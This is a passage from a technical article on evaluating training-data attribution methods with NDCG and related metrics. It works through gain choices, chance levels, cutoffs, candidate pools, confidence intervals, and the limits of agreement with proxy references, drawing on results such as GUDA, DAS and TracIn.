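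A similar trade-off between ranking first place correctly and ranking the rest correctly appears in GUDA's CIFAR-10 experiment. Murata and colleagues tested several ways to turn individual image scores into class scores for DAS, an attribution method for diffusion models.

| How DAS scores a class | Top-1 agreement | Share of the reference's top three found | Spearman correlation | NDCG@3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
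| Average over all its pictures | 0.716 | 0.473 | 0.267 | 0.675 |
| Average over its ten highest-scoring pictures | 0.693 | 0.480 | 0.278 | 0.674 |

The first version identified the top class more often, while the second was slightly better on the top three as a set and on the full ranking. Their NDCG@3 scores were almost equal. A flatter gain function might have put the second version ahead.

Even with exponential gain, NDCG can be high when the top-ranked group is wrong. Swapping the first two of ten groups and keeping the third in place gives an NDCG@3 of 0.872. This helps explain how Murata and colleagues' ELBO and log-likelihood references could reach an NDCG@3 of 0.939 while agreeing on the top class for only 68.3% of images. If every mismatch had been a swap of this kind, the average would have been 0.683 + 0.317 × 0.872 = 0.959, the maximum possible at that rate of agreement. The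 reported 0.939 is close to this maximum, so most of the disagreements were probably about the order of the leading classes.

GUDA's art-style results don't seem to follow the printed formula. One method identified the top style less often than chance but scored 0.588. A random ordering would average 0.185 with exponential gain and 0.558 with linear gain. GUDA's own scores of 0.677 on the CIFAR-10 classes and 0.734 on the styles may therefore have been computed with different gains.

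### What ranks leave out

Rank-based grades keep the order of the influences and discard their size. Suppose the three largest influences are 10, 1 and 0.9 for one query, and 0.011, 0.010 and 0.009 for another. Both sets get grades of 10, 9 and 8, although one group accounts for most of the effect in the first query and the leading groups are nearly equal in the second. If the measurement noise has a standard deviation of 0.005, the gap between first and second place in the second query is a fifth of that, and another round of retraining could easily put a different group first.

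Raw gain does distinguish the two queries. To apply it to methods A and B, suppose the remaining influences fall in equal steps, from 0.8 to 0.2 in the first query and from 0.008 to 0.002 in the second.

| Gain | First query: A, B | Second query: A, B |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, from ranks | 0.591, 0.892 | 0.591, 0.892 |
| Exponential, from ranks | 0.696, 0.499 | 0.696, 0.499 |
| Raw | 0.927, 0.178 | 0.631, 0.902 |

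With raw gain, A scores higher than B on the query where one group dominates and lower on the query where the influences are similar. With a rank-based gain, both queries are scored as if influence halved with each rank (exponential gain) or fell in equal steps (linear gain).

An evaluator who prefers ranks can report both the NDCG and how concentrated the reference influences are. *STRIDE* (2026) calculates concentration measures for attribution scores, including the share of total absolute influence held by the top 10% of examples. The top group holds 65% of the total in the first query here and 17% in the second.

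Binary gain discards even the order within the top k. In Heo and colleagues' NDCG@20, the 20 most influential conversations all get the same gain, and the 21st gets none, however close its score is to the 20th's. A compression method that missed the most influential conversation but ranked the other 19 first would still score 0.968, the same as if it had missed only the 20th.

Raw gain tends to lower NDCG when the influences are noisy. *Aligning Data-Driven Predictors with Allocation* (2026), a paper on models that predict survival times, explains why for NDCG in general. If the measured gains are right on average, so is the DCG of a fixed list. But the ideal DCG comes from sorting the measured gains, which tends to put overestimated ones on top. This makes the ideal DCG too high and the NDCG too low.

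Suppose two training examples each have a true effect of 1, so either order is correct. Each measurement is too high or too low by 0.5 with equal probability. At k = 1, a method that always returns the first example scores 1 in three of the four equally likely cases. In the fourth, the first example is measured at 0.5 and the second at 1.5, so the method scores 0.333. Its average NDCG is 0.833, although it can't do any better.

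*Aligning Data-Driven Predictors with Allocation* points out that this bias doesn't change the order of two models scored on the same data, because both have the same ideal DCG. That argument applies to a single ranking task, but in an average over many queries, each query has its own noisy ideal DCG, so two methods with close scores could still switch order.

### Equal weight for every query

NDCG divides DCG by the ideal DCG, so a query with tiny influences has the same maximum score as one with large influences, even when the gains are the raw influences. If every influence for a query were a thousand times smaller, its DCG and ideal DCG would shrink by the same factor and its NDCG would stay the same. With raw gains, NDCG therefore reflects the relative sizes of the influences within a query but not their absolute sizes.

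Heo and colleagues average the NDCG scores of all their queries, as scikit-learn's function also does. Järvelin and Kekäläinen also describe another order of operations, in which the evaluator first averages the DCG over queries and then divides by the average ideal DCG. Queries with larger gains then count for more. With the raw influences of the two example queries, the two procedures give quite different results:

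| Procedure | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the two NDCG scores | 0.779 | 0.540 |
| Average DCG divided by average ideal DCG | 0.927 | 0.179 |

In the second procedure, the query with tiny influences barely affects the result, which is an advantage if those influences are mostly noise. But one query with very large influences can determine the result of the whole comparison, and its influences may be large for an uninteresting reason. With influence functions, for instance, a query whose gradient has a larger norm gets proportionally larger scores for all training examples.

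With rank-based or binary grades, normalizing DCG before or after averaging across queries gives the same result if all queries have the same pool size and cutoff. Every query then has the same ideal DCG, so grading already gives them equal weight. To keep noisy queries from diluting the average, the evaluator can exclude those whose reference effects are no larger than the noise and report how many she excluded.

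### Negative influence

Some training data work against the behaviour in the query. An evaluator can treat such data in at least four ways, and the choice matters. For example, if four training items P, Q, R and S have influences of 6, 2, 0 and −8, removing S would strengthen the behaviour more than removing P would weaken it.

| Treatment of the influences | Method returns P, Q, R | Method returns P, Q, S | Method returns S, P, Q |
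|---|---|---|---|
| Signed ranks, linear gain | 1.000 | 0.927 | 0.729 |
| Raw, with negative values set to 0 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.659 |
| Absolute size | 0.568 | 0.881 | 1.000 |
| Raw and signed | 1.000 | 0.449 | −0.443 |

Setting negative values to zero gives harmful and irrelevant examples the same grade, so the score doesn't show which of the two a method listed in third place. Binary grades have the same effect when the evaluator takes the top k from signed scores. Heo and colleagues do this without clipping or absolute values, so a conversation that had a strong negative influence on the output gets a grade of 0, as does one that had no effect.

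Signed ranks put S only one grade below R, at the bottom. Murata and colleagues rank the groups by signed ELBO difference and take a negative or near-zero score as a sign of little influence. This is reasonable for scores near zero. But a strongly negative score means the model explains the picture better when it trains without the group, which is a substantial effect in the other direction.

Ranking by absolute size suits a developer who wants to find every training example that mattered, in either direction. But it mixes examples that promoted the output with examples that opposed it, so the best list for the query begins with the example that did most to prevent the output. To learn what suppressed a behaviour, for example why a model seldom refuses a certain kind of request, she can reverse all the signs and compute a separate NDCG for the opposing examples.

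Signed raw gains penalise a method for listing an opposing example as a cause. *IR Evaluation and Learning in the Presence of Forbidden Documents* uses a similar penalty in search, giving negative grades to documents that a search engine should keep from the user, with larger negative grades for the worse ones. The penalty makes sense in attribution too, because mistaking an opposing example for a cause is arguably a worse error than listing an irrelevant one.

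With negative gains, however, the score can leave the range from 0 to 1, as scikit-learn's documentation warns. The ideal DCG can also become tiny or negative. Consider a pool of two items at k = 2:

| Influences | Ideal DCG | DCG of the reversed order | NDCG of the reversed order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and −1.5 | 0.054 | −0.869 | −16.2 |
| −1 and −2 | −2.262 | −2.631 | 1.163 |

In the first row, the query would lower an average over 100 queries by 0.17 compared with a perfect score. In the second row, the wrong order scores higher than the right one because dividing one negative number by another reverses the comparison. scikit-learn deprecated negative true scores in version 1.2 and announced that they would later raise an error.

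An evaluator who wants to keep the penalty can rescale the score between the worst and the best possible DCG:

rescaled score = (DCG − worst DCG) / (ideal DCG − worst DCG)

For P, Q, R and S, the order S, R, Q gives the worst DCG@3, which is −7. The three lists in the earlier table then score 1.000, 0.720 and 0.265, and every possible list scores between 0 and 1. These values aren't comparable with ordinary NDCG scores, which use a DCG of zero as the baseline.

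### Ties

Training examples can be tied in a method's scores or in the reference. *STRIDE* reports the fraction of training examples to which a method assigns exactly zero influence. A method that assigns zero to most of the pool does not rank those examples relative to one another.

Suppose three of ten items are relevant, with binary gain and k = 3. A method gives one relevant item a positive score and the other nine zero. Its NDCG@3 is 1.000 if the software puts the other two relevant items next, and 0.469 if it puts them last. Many programs keep tied items in their order in the file. If the evaluator has saved the items in reference order, a method that gives every item the same score can get a perfect NDCG.

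*Computing Information Retrieval Performance Measures Efficiently in the Presence of Tied Scores* (McSherry and Najork, 2008) adapts six metrics, including NDCG, to handle ties. One approach it discusses is to average the metric over the possible orders of the tied items. In the example, each of the nine tied items is relevant with probability 2/9, so the expected DCG is 1 + 2/9 × (0.631 + 0.5) = 1.251 and the NDCG is 0.587.

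scikit-learn's function averages over ties by default. An option to ignore them makes the calculation faster, but its documentation includes a case in which the score at k = 1 then drops from 0.75 to 0.5. The averaging applies only to the scores of the method under test, so the evaluator has to deal with ties in the reference herself.

With rank-based grades, if two groups tie for first place, an arbitrary tie-break such as alphabetical order gives one an exponential gain of 1,023 and the other 511. Giving both the average gain of 767 avoids this. Averaging their ranks first gives both a grade of 9.5 and a gain of 723, so a paper should state which average it uses.

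Binary grades can be arbitrary at the boundary between relevant and irrelevant. Suppose only five of 1,000 training examples have any effect, all of it positive. An evaluator who marks the top 20 as relevant has to pick the other 15 arbitrarily from examples with no effect, so she should mark only the five.

Measured effects are rarely equal, but many differ by less than the noise. An evaluator can give the same grade to items whose effects she can't tell apart, much as Sun and colleagues ignored near-ties when they trained AirRep. For instance, she could give a 2 to clearly large effects, a 1 to other clearly positive ones and a 0 to the rest, which would resemble the small scales that search researchers use.

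### Choosing a gain for the purpose

Exponential gain suits the task of naming one main source because it gives most of the credit for ranking that source first. Top-1 agreement and mean reciprocal rank measure success at this task more directly and are easier to interpret.

Binary gain is a better fit for a developer who will read all of the first k documents, provided that missing any of them would be about equally bad. Linear gain gives partial credit for near misses, so it suits a small pool of groups, such as ten image classes, in which the fourth most influential group is still of interest. With linear gain, B's list earns credit for all three of its groups, whereas with binary gain it earns nothing for the fourth most influential one.

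Dividing credit or money depends on the size of the effects, so raw gain is the only suitable choice of the four. Negative values should be set to zero if nobody is to pay for having opposed an output. The reference also needs enough retraining runs to make the sizes reliable. NDCG still tests only whether a method's order is right. Suppose three artists' pictures have influences of 10, 1 and 0.9, and a method scores them 1.0, 0.9 and 0.8. Its NDCG is 1. If a company split $100 in proportion to the method's scores, the artists would receive about $37, $33 and $30 instead of the $84, $8 and $8 that the reference implies. About $47 of the $100 would go to the wrong people. For this purpose the evaluator should compare the shares themselves.

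## Cutoff, candidate pool and chance level

The choice of gain also affects the score a randomly shuffled list would get. An NDCG of 0.6 may be excellent or no better than chance, depending on the gain, the cutoff k and the candidate pool.

### What a random ordering scores

In a random ordering, each item is equally likely to land in any position. The expected gain at every position is therefore the mean gain of the pool, and the evaluator can calculate the chance level without running anything:

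chance level = mean gain × (1/log₂(2) + 1/log₂(3) + … + 1/log₂(k + 1)) / ideal DCG@k

For ten items with grades from 10 down to 1, the exponential gains add up to 2,036, with a mean of 203.6. The first three discounts add up to 2.131 and the ideal DCG@3 is 1,472.9, so the chance level is 203.6 × 2.131 / 1,472.9 = 0.295. With linear gain, the chance level for the same shuffled lists is 5.5 × 2.131 / 19.68 = 0.596, about twice as high.

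| Gain, for ten items | k = 1 | k = 3 | k = 5 | k = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binary, three relevant items | 0.300 | 0.300 | 0.415 | 0.640 |
| Linear, from ranks | 0.550 | 0.596 | 0.648 | 0.834 |
| Exponential, from ranks | 0.199 | 0.295 | 0.387 | 0.589 |

The binary row starts to rise after k = 3 because an ideal list has all three relevant items in its first three places, while a random list may have some further down. Over the whole list, even a method that ranks the three relevant items last scores 0.425.

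If the evaluator marks exactly the reference's top k as relevant, the chance level is k divided by the size of the pool. Heo and colleagues marked 20 of 1,000 conversations for their NDCG@20 on OLMo 2, so their chance level is 0.02, which leaves almost the whole scale to separate good methods from bad ones. Linear gain on the ranks of the same 1,000 conversations would have raised the chance level to 0.504.

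### How the cutoff changes the result

Suppose two methods each rank ten images, three of which are relevant. Method X places the relevant images 1st, 9th and 10th, and method Y places them 2nd, 3rd and 4th.

| Cutoff | X | Y | Chance level |
|---|---|---|---|
| k = 1 | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.300 |
| k = 3 | 0.469 | 0.531 | 0.300 |
| k = 5 | 0.469 | 0.733 | 0.415 |
| k = 10 | 0.746 | 0.733 | 0.640 |

X leads at k = 1, Y leads at k = 3 and k = 5, and X leads again over the whole list. An evaluator who picks the cutoff after seeing these numbers can make either method win. Evaluators should choose the cutoff beforehand, based on how many items someone will read or act on.

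Scoring the whole list avoids choosing a cutoff but brings the scores closer together. In their 2013 analysis of NDCG, Wang and colleagues proved that with the logarithmic discount, the whole-list score tends to 1 for every ranking method, including a random one, as the list grows. The discount falls so slowly that most of the total comes from deep positions, where neighbouring items have almost the same weight. The score approaches 1 slowly. If a tenth of the items are relevant, a random ordering scores 0.46 on average for 100 items, 0.59 for 1,000 and 0.82 for a million.

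The theorem assumes a fixed set of grades and a stable share of items with each grade. Attribution evaluations often violate these assumptions. With exactly 20 relevant items, the whole-list chance level falls as the pool grows, from 0.350 for 1,000 items to 0.155 for a million. With exponential gain applied to ranks, it also falls, from 0.589 for ten items to 0.160 for 1,000.

Under the theorem's assumptions, small differences between whole-list scores can still be informative. Wang and colleagues also proved that if two ranking methods differ substantially, the same one will almost certainly score higher on every sufficiently large dataset. They tested this on 40 popular web queries with 5,000 clicked documents each, using two trained ranking models and one that assigned random scores. The three NDCG curves nearly coincided, but an enlarged plot showed clear gaps between them. So a consistent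 gap between whole-list scores of 0.90 and 0.91 might be evidence that one method is better than the other, even though a score of 0.9 is not in itself evidence that a method is good.

They recommend letting k grow with the list. If k is a fixed fraction of the list and the grades are binary, the position discount matters less and less as the list grows, and NDCG@k approaches precision (when at least k items are relevant) or recall (when fewer are). With a tenth of the items relevant and k set to a fifth of the list, the score of a random ordering tends to 0.2 instead of 1.

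A constant k performs worse in their theory because the score depends on a few items whose grades are partly random, so it doesn't converge as the list grows. This matters less in attribution, where evaluators average over many queries. A developer who reads 20 documents also has a good reason to keep k at 20, whatever the size of the training set.

### GUDA's scores against chance

Murata and colleagues used NDCG@3 with ten classes for CIFAR-10 and 16 styles for the art experiment, so the chance levels differ. The table uses exponential gain for CIFAR-10, as in their printed formula, and linear gain for the styles, for reasons explained below. The last column is (score − chance) / (1 − chance), the share of the distance from chance to a perfect score that the score covers.

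| Experiment and method | Top-1 agreement | NDCG@3 | Chance level | Share of the distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10: GUDA | 0.727 | 0.677 | 0.295 | 0.54 |
| CIFAR-10: DAS | 0.716 | 0.675 | 0.295 | 0.54 |
| CIFAR-10: CLIP similarity | 0.662 | 0.646 | 0.295 | 0.50 |
| CIFAR-10: TRAK | 0.118 | 0.317 | 0.295 | 0.03 |
| Styles: GUDA | 0.456 | 0.734 | 0.558 | 0.40 |
| Styles: CLIP similarity | 0.338 | 0.672 | 0.558 | 0.26 |
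| Styles: unlearning the picture | 0.047 | 0.588 | 0.558 | 0.07 |

TRAK's NDCG of 0.317 on CIFAR-10 is only slightly above what a shuffled list would get, even though it is about half of GUDA's 0.677. Its other scores are also only slightly above chance, including top-1 agreement (0.118 against 0.100) and mean reciprocal rank (0.313 against 0.293). With linear gain, the chance level for NDCG would be 0.596, which would put TRAK far below chance on NDCG but above chance on every other metric. The CIFAR-10 results therefore fit the printed formula.

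In the style results, however, the picture-unlearning baseline, a 2024 method by Wang and others, scored 0.588, far above the chance level of 0.185 given by the printed formula.

The baseline's other scores limit how high its NDCG@3 could be under the printed formula. It had the right style in first place for 4.7% of pictures, a mean reciprocal rank of 0.214, and 24.9% of the reference's top three styles in its own top three. The following mix of lists matches all three figures and gives the highest possible NDCG@3:

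| What the method's first three contain | Share of pictures | Highest possible NDCG@3 |
|---|---|---|
| The reference's top style in first place, but not its second or third | 4.7% | 0.771 |
| The reference's top style in second place, but not its second or third | 24.6% | 0.546 |
| The reference's second style in first place, but not its top or third | 45.4% | 0.424 |
| None of the reference's top three | 25.3% | 0.125 |

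The average is 0.39, well below the reported 0.588. The same calculation gives a maximum of 0.53 for CLIP similarity, which scored 0.672, and 0.67 for GUDA, which scored 0.734. Linear gain is compatible with all three scores and gives a chance level of 0.558, just below the lowest score.

This is an inference from arithmetic on published averages, and it could be checked against the code that Murata and colleagues released. If it is right, the methods may well rank in the same order under either gain, since GUDA also has the highest top-1 agreement. But the style scores are not comparable with the CIFAR-10 scores. GUDA's NDCG@3 rises from 0.677 on the CIFAR-10 classes to 0.734 on the styles, while its top-1 agreement drops from 0.727 to 0.456. After adjusting for chance, its NDCG@3 also drops, from 0.54 to 0.40.

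Random ordering is a weak baseline. An evaluator can also test a fixed list that ignores the query, such as the groups sorted by their average influence over a separate set of queries. If horses are the most influential class for 30% of pictures, always ranking horses first gives a top-1 agreement of 0.30.

Such a fixed preference might explain an oddity in the style results. Murata and colleagues describe the picture-unlearning baseline as performing near randomly, and its top-1 agreement and mean reciprocal rank support this. But its top-3 overlap of 0.249 is more than five standard errors above the chance level of 0.188, if the 320 pictures are treated as independent. The baseline may carry some information about the second and third styles, or it may favour a few styles that are often among the reference's top three. Scoring a fixed list would help distinguish these explanations.

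Akyürek and colleagues included an uninformed baseline in their fact-tracing benchmark that gives the same top score to every training example with the same answer as the query. The baseline's mean reciprocal rank on real facts was 14.5%, compared with 48.6% for TracIn on the fine-tuned model, so TracIn must have done more than match answers.

### When the metrics disagree

The CIFAR-10 methods rank differently on Spearman correlation and top-1 agreement. D-TRAK came fifth of six on top-1 agreement (0.609) but third on Spearman correlation (0.258), ahead of CLIP similarity. The two metrics disagree more when the reference uses log-likelihood instead of the ELBO. GUDA still had the best top-1 agreement (0.645), but its Spearman correlation (0.187) was lower than that of every method except TRAK. D-TRAK had the highest Spearman correlation (0.260).

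Both orders are valid. GUDA is the better choice for finding the main source of a picture, while D-TRAK might be better for roughly ranking all ten classes. NDCG@3 scores the top three positions, rather than only the first or all ten, so it can hide this difference.

GUDA and DAS have nearly equal NDCG@3 scores, at 0.677 and 0.675. Murata and colleagues compared them under three versions of the reference. For the third version, they moved 5% of each class's pictures into other classes and retrained the leave-one-class-out models.

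| Reference | NDCG@3: GUDA, DAS | Top-1 agreement: GUDA, DAS |
|---|---|---|
| ELBO | 0.677, 0.675 | 0.727, 0.716 |
| Log-likelihood | 0.618, 0.630 | 0.645, 0.639 |
| ELBO, with 5% of pictures in the wrong class | 0.649, 0.645 | 0.673, 0.666 |

On NDCG@3, DAS trails with the ELBO reference but leads by six times as much with the log-likelihood reference. Changing GUDA's settings also shifts its score by more than 0.002. Fine-tuning the model to forget a class for 30 passes instead of 20 lowers its NDCG@3 to 0.670, and the other learning rates in the paper give 0.665 to 0.673. The published settings of both methods are the best, or tied for the best, among those tested. If they were chosen using the same 2,048 pictures, both scores are slightly too high.

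### Intervals over queries

A different sample of queries would give somewhat different averages. To see whether a gap between two methods could be due to the choice of queries, the evaluator subtracts one method's NDCG from the other's for each query. The standard deviation of these differences, divided by the square root of the number of queries, is the standard error. The average difference plus or minus about two standard errors is a 95% confidence interval.

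Working with per-picture differences matters because some pictures are easy for both methods and some are hard for both. Suppose each method's NDCG has a standard deviation of 0.30 across pictures and the two methods' scores correlate at 0.8, so that the differences have a standard deviation of 0.19. With 2,048 pictures, the paired interval for GUDA's lead over DAS is 0.002 ± 0.008, which includes zero. Treating the two averages as independent would widen the interval to ± 0.018. Under these assumptions, narrowing the paired interval to ± 0.002 would take about 35,000 pictures.

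The evaluator can also use the bootstrap, which doesn't assume that the average follows a bell curve. She draws 2,048 pictures at random with replacement, recomputes the average difference, and repeats this at least 1,000 times. She then takes the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

For top-1 agreement, the published averages are enough for a rough check on whether a gap could be due to chance. GUDA named the top class correctly for about 23 more of the 2,048 pictures than DAS did. That gap is within the range of chance if there were more than about 140 pictures on which only one of the two methods was right. On the styles, GUDA was right for about 146 of 320 pictures and CLIP similarity for about 108. That gap would be 2.4 standard errors even if the two methods were never right on the same picture, so the style result is much more secure, although it comes from fewer pictures.

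These calculations treat the queries as independent, which they may not be. The 320 style pictures come in sets of 20 whose prompts describe the same style, so an evaluator could resample whole styles instead of single pictures. All queries also share the same retrained models. If the model retrained without deer happened to train badly, deer would look influential for many pictures at once, and an interval computed over queries would not reflect this.

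Different intervals also cover different kinds of uncertainty. Heo and colleagues give 95% intervals for LDS on GPT-2 by resampling the 100 training subsets, with the queries held fixed. Akyürek and colleagues averaged their results over three random selections of 200 queries and reported the spread. TracIn scored 48.6% ± 4.4 percentage points on the fine-tuned model, so a method scoring 51% would not clearly have been better.

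### The size of the candidate pool

The position of a training example depends on how many others it competes with. If a share s of random training texts outscores it, its expected rank in a pool of n is

expected rank = 1 + s × (n − 1)

An example outscored by one random text in a thousand ranks about 2nd among 1,000 candidates and about 1,000th among a million. With NDCG@20, it gets 63% of the credit for first place in the small pool and almost certainly none in the large one, although its influence score is the same in both.

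Pool size also affects the agreement between two estimators. Suppose the scores of a compressed method and its reference both follow a bell curve and correlate at 0.9. Their top-20 lists would share about 58% of their items in a pool of 1,000, but only about 32% in a pool of a million. The top 20 of a million lie much further out in the tail, where small errors more often decide which items make the list. Real influence scores may have heavier tails than a bell curve, so these percentages only illustrate the effect.

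The OLMo 2 scores of Heo and colleagues therefore apply to pools of 1,000 conversations, where the top 20 are the top 2%. Most of the 20 most influential conversations in the whole fine-tuning set would be missing from the sample. Heo and colleagues checked that agreement with EK-FAC tracks LDS on GPT-2, where they ranked every block of the training text. The OLMo 2 experiment relies on that check but ranks only a sample of the fine-tuning set.

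### Which distractors to include

A small pool can still be demanding if the evaluator chooses the wrong answers well. Akyürek and colleagues could not afford to run TracIn on all 1.56 million training exercises for each query. They considered compressing the gradients, but a poor result could then have been the fault of either the method or the compression. Instead, they built a pool for each query from four sets:

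- all the training examples that state the queried fact
- the 100 examples that BM25 ranked highest, which share many words with the query
- 100 random examples with the same answer as the query, because attribution methods tend to retrieve these
- 100 random examples, the same ones for every query

The first set ensures that every method can find all the correct examples. The second makes BM25's scores exact, since the pool contains everything BM25 would have ranked at the top of the full set. Other methods may rank different incorrect exercises from the full 1.56 million above the correct ones, and most of those exercises are missing from the pool. Their mean reciprocal rank on the pool is therefore an upper bound on their mean reciprocal rank on the full set.

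A method that loses to BM25 on the pool, as every attribution method did on the real facts, would therefore also lose on the full set. A win on the pool might not hold on the full set, however. On the invented facts, TracIn had a mean reciprocal rank of 100% and BM25 had 87.7%, but TracIn's figure is an upper bound and BM25's is exact, so TracIn could in principle fall behind BM25 when ranking all 3.19 million exercises in that dataset.

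The same bias can favour a new method in other evaluations. If the distractors come from an older method's top results, the pool contains many of the older method's mistakes and few of the new one's. Drawing distractors from the top results of every method compared would treat the methods more evenly.

### Sampled metrics in recommender research

Recommender-system researchers often rank the items a user chose against a small random sample of distractors from the catalogue, because ranking the full catalogue takes too long. Krichene and Rendle show in *On Sampled Metrics for Item Recommendation (Extended Abstract)* that this sampling can change which of two systems looks better, even on average over many samples. Adding queries therefore doesn't solve the problem.

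In attribution, for example, suppose each query has one true source among a million texts. Method A ranks the source first for 20% of queries and in the middle of the list for the rest. Method B always ranks it 1,001st. The small pool contains the source and 99 random texts.

| Method | NDCG@10, all million texts | Average NDCG@10, pool of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| B | 0.00 | 0.96 |

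A developer who reads the top ten documents would find the source for a fifth of her queries with method A and for none with method B. In the small pool, B still gets a nearly perfect score, because a random sample of 99 texts seldom includes any of the 1,000 that outrank the source.

The original paper, *On Sampled Metrics for Item Recommendation* (2020), adds that the metrics differ less from one another as the sample gets smaller. With a single distractor, the source can only rank first or second, so precision, reciprocal rank and NDCG all depend on that one comparison. Several metrics reported on a very small pool may therefore measure nearly the same thing.

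Krichene and Rendle advise against sampling and propose corrections for studies that can't avoid it. But a sample still limits how much an evaluator can learn from one query. With 999 random distractors, a source that ranks 500th in a million will come out on top about 60% of the time, and the evaluator then can't tell it from a source that ranks first in the full pool.

An attribution evaluation with 1,000 random candidates has the same weakness if it is meant to predict how methods would perform on the full training set. The evaluator can look for signs of this by scoring the methods with 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 candidates, recomputing the reference each time. If the order of the methods changes as the pool grows, the result from the smallest pool doesn't justify choosing between them for the full set.

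### What to report beside the score

A reader can interpret an NDCG score only with the details that determine its scale and its uncertainty. For GUDA's CIFAR-10 result, they would look like this:

| Detail | GUDA on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|
| NDCG and cutoff | 0.677 at k = 3 |
| Grades and gain | Grades from ranks, gain of 2^grade − 1 |
| Candidate pool | All ten classes |
| Chance level | 0.295, from the formula |
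| One fixed list for every query | Not reported |
| Repeat of the reference with new training seeds | Not reported |
| Lead over the closest rival | 0.002 over DAS, without an interval |
| Top-1 agreement | 0.727, with a chance level of 0.100 |

If the candidate pool is a sample of the training set, the paper should also give the full set's size and explain how the distractors were chosen. Publishing the score for each query lets others compute paired confidence intervals for comparisons with their own methods.

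Evaluators can also give every item a random score and run these scores through the evaluation code they use for the methods. The average NDCG should match the chance level from the formula. For the 16 art styles, an average near 0.56 instead of 0.185 would show that the code uses linear gain.

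## Why agreement with a proxy need not explain the model's behaviour

An NDCG score far above chance, even with a narrow interval, measures only agreement with a reference. Suppose the developer whose chatbot gives dangerous advice about a medicine has an attribution method that scores well against EK-FAC influence. She may reason that the method agrees with EK-FAC and that EK-FAC reflects how training shaped the model, so the method's top-ranked documents explain the advice. Her conclusion can be false even if both premises are true, because the method may agree with EK-FAC where EK-FAC is wrong, or EK-FAC may accurately measure something other than what she wants to explain.

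### Agreement does not chain

Suppose a method's ranking has a Spearman correlation of 0.8 with a proxy's ranking, and the proxy's has a correlation of 0.6 with the ranking by true effect. The method's correlation with the true effects can still be exactly zero, as it is for these five documents:

| Document | Place in the method's ranking | Place in the proxy's ranking | Place by true effect |
|---|---|---|---|
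| A | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| C | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| D | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| E | 4 | 5 | 5 |

The method puts B first, though B has only the fourth-largest effect, and puts D last, though D has the second-largest.

The bound for a student and its teacher, r·t ± √((1 − r²)(1 − t²)), applies here too. With r = 0.8 and t = 0.6 it gives 0.48 ± 0.48, a range from 0 to 0.96. To see why, suppose we subtract the mean from each list of scores or ranks and treat the result as an arrow with one coordinate per training example. The correlation between two lists is then the cosine of the angle between their arrows. Correlations of 0.8 and 0.6 correspond to angles of 36.9° and 53.1°, which add up to 90°, so the method's arrow can be up to 90° from the arrow of true effects, where the correlation is 0. For positive r and t, the bound guarantees a positive correlation only if r² + t² is greater than 1.

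A proxy may reflect both a document's similarity to the query and its true effect on the model's behaviour. Suppose the proxy score is 0.8 times similarity plus 0.6 times true effect, where the two are uncorrelated and have equal variance. A method that computes only similarity then correlates with the proxy at 0.8 and with the true effects at 0. A method that recovers the true effects exactly correlates with the proxy at only 0.6, so an evaluator who trusted the proxy would choose the similarity method.

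This is close to the worst case. If the method's departures from the proxy are uncorrelated with the true effects, the method's correlation with those effects is the product of the two agreement scores, 0.48. But we can't tell from those scores alone whether the departures are uncorrelated with the true effects.

A method can have a high NDCG against a proxy, and the proxy a high NDCG against the true effects, while the method has a low NDCG against the true effects. Suppose there are ten documents, with gains running from 10 for the top-ranked document to 1 for the lowest, and k = 1. If the method's first document is second in the proxy's ranking, the method scores 0.9 against the proxy. If the proxy's first document has the largest true effect, the proxy scores 1.0 against the true effects. That perfect score doesn't depend on how the proxy orders the other nine documents, so the method's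 first document may have the smallest true effect, which would give the method 0.1, the lowest possible score. If 0.9 and 1.0 were correlations, the method's correlation with the true effects would have to be 0.9.

### The question behind an influence score

Even a proxy without errors may not fit the developer's purpose. *Which Influence Are We Estimating?* defines an influence question by three choices: the behaviour to measure, the change to make to the training data, and the training process that turns the changed data into a new model. The influence of a training example is then

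influence = behaviour of the changed model − behaviour of the original model

averaged over any randomness in training. For the gazelle photograph, an evaluator could measure the loss, or how far "gazelle" leads the next most likely label. She could delete a training image or count it twice. She could retrain from scratch or take one more training step. Each combination is a different question with its own correct ranking.

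Existing methods make these choices implicitly:

| Method | Behaviour | Change to the data | Training process |
|---|---|---|---|
| Representation similarity | Output of a final linear layer on the query | Add a term that raises the same output on the example | One step |
| Gradient similarity | Loss on the query | Give the example more weight | One step |
| TracIn | Loss on the query | Give the example more weight | Steps at several checkpoints |
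| Influence functions | Loss on the query | Give the example very slightly more weight | Re-optimisation near the trained model |
| Leave-one-out | Any chosen behaviour | Remove the example | Retraining |

Representation similarity appears in this table even though it doesn't simulate any training. The paper shows that it exactly measures the influence of a training example in one hypothetical gradient step. This step keeps the network's features φ fixed and changes only a final linear layer w, so the output on the query q is w·φ(q). A step that raises the output on training example x moves w by ηφ(x), where η is the step size. The output on the query then rises by η times φ(q)·φ(x), which is the similarity score times a constant. The step ignores the example's label and was not part of the model's actual training.

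The paper uses "specification mismatch" for disagreement between scores that are meant to answer different questions. Approximation error is the gap between a score and the exact answer to its own question. If two methods are meant to answer the same question and their scores disagree, at least one is inaccurate, but we can't tell which from the disagreement alone.

### Exact rankings that disagree

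To separate the two problems, the paper used logistic regression on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing. Logistic regression has a single best solution, which a computer can find almost exactly. Each run had 20,000 training images and ranked 1,000 candidates for each of 1,000 queries. The rankings in each row of the table differ in only one choice.

| Choice that differs | Rankings compared | Kendall correlation | Shared part of the top 5% |
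|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | Loss and soft margin | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Behaviour | Loss and hard margin | 0.747 | 0.934 |
| Behaviour | Loss and logit | 0.408 | 0.792 |
| Change to the data | Removal and extra weight of 0.00001 | 0.980 | 0.941 |
| Change to the data | Removal and extra weight of 0.1 | 0.771 | 0.593 |
| Training process | One step and five steps | 0.957 | 0.914 |
| Training process | One step and re-optimisation | 0.043 | 0.384 |

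A logit is the raw score that the model gives a class before it converts the scores to probabilities. The hard margin is the correct class's logit minus the largest of the others. If the correct class is "coat" and the highest-scoring other class is "shirt", training on an image can raise the logit for "coat" but raise the logit for "shirt" even more, which increases the correct class's logit and decreases the hard margin. The soft margin improves exactly when the loss does, so the two always give the same exact ranking.

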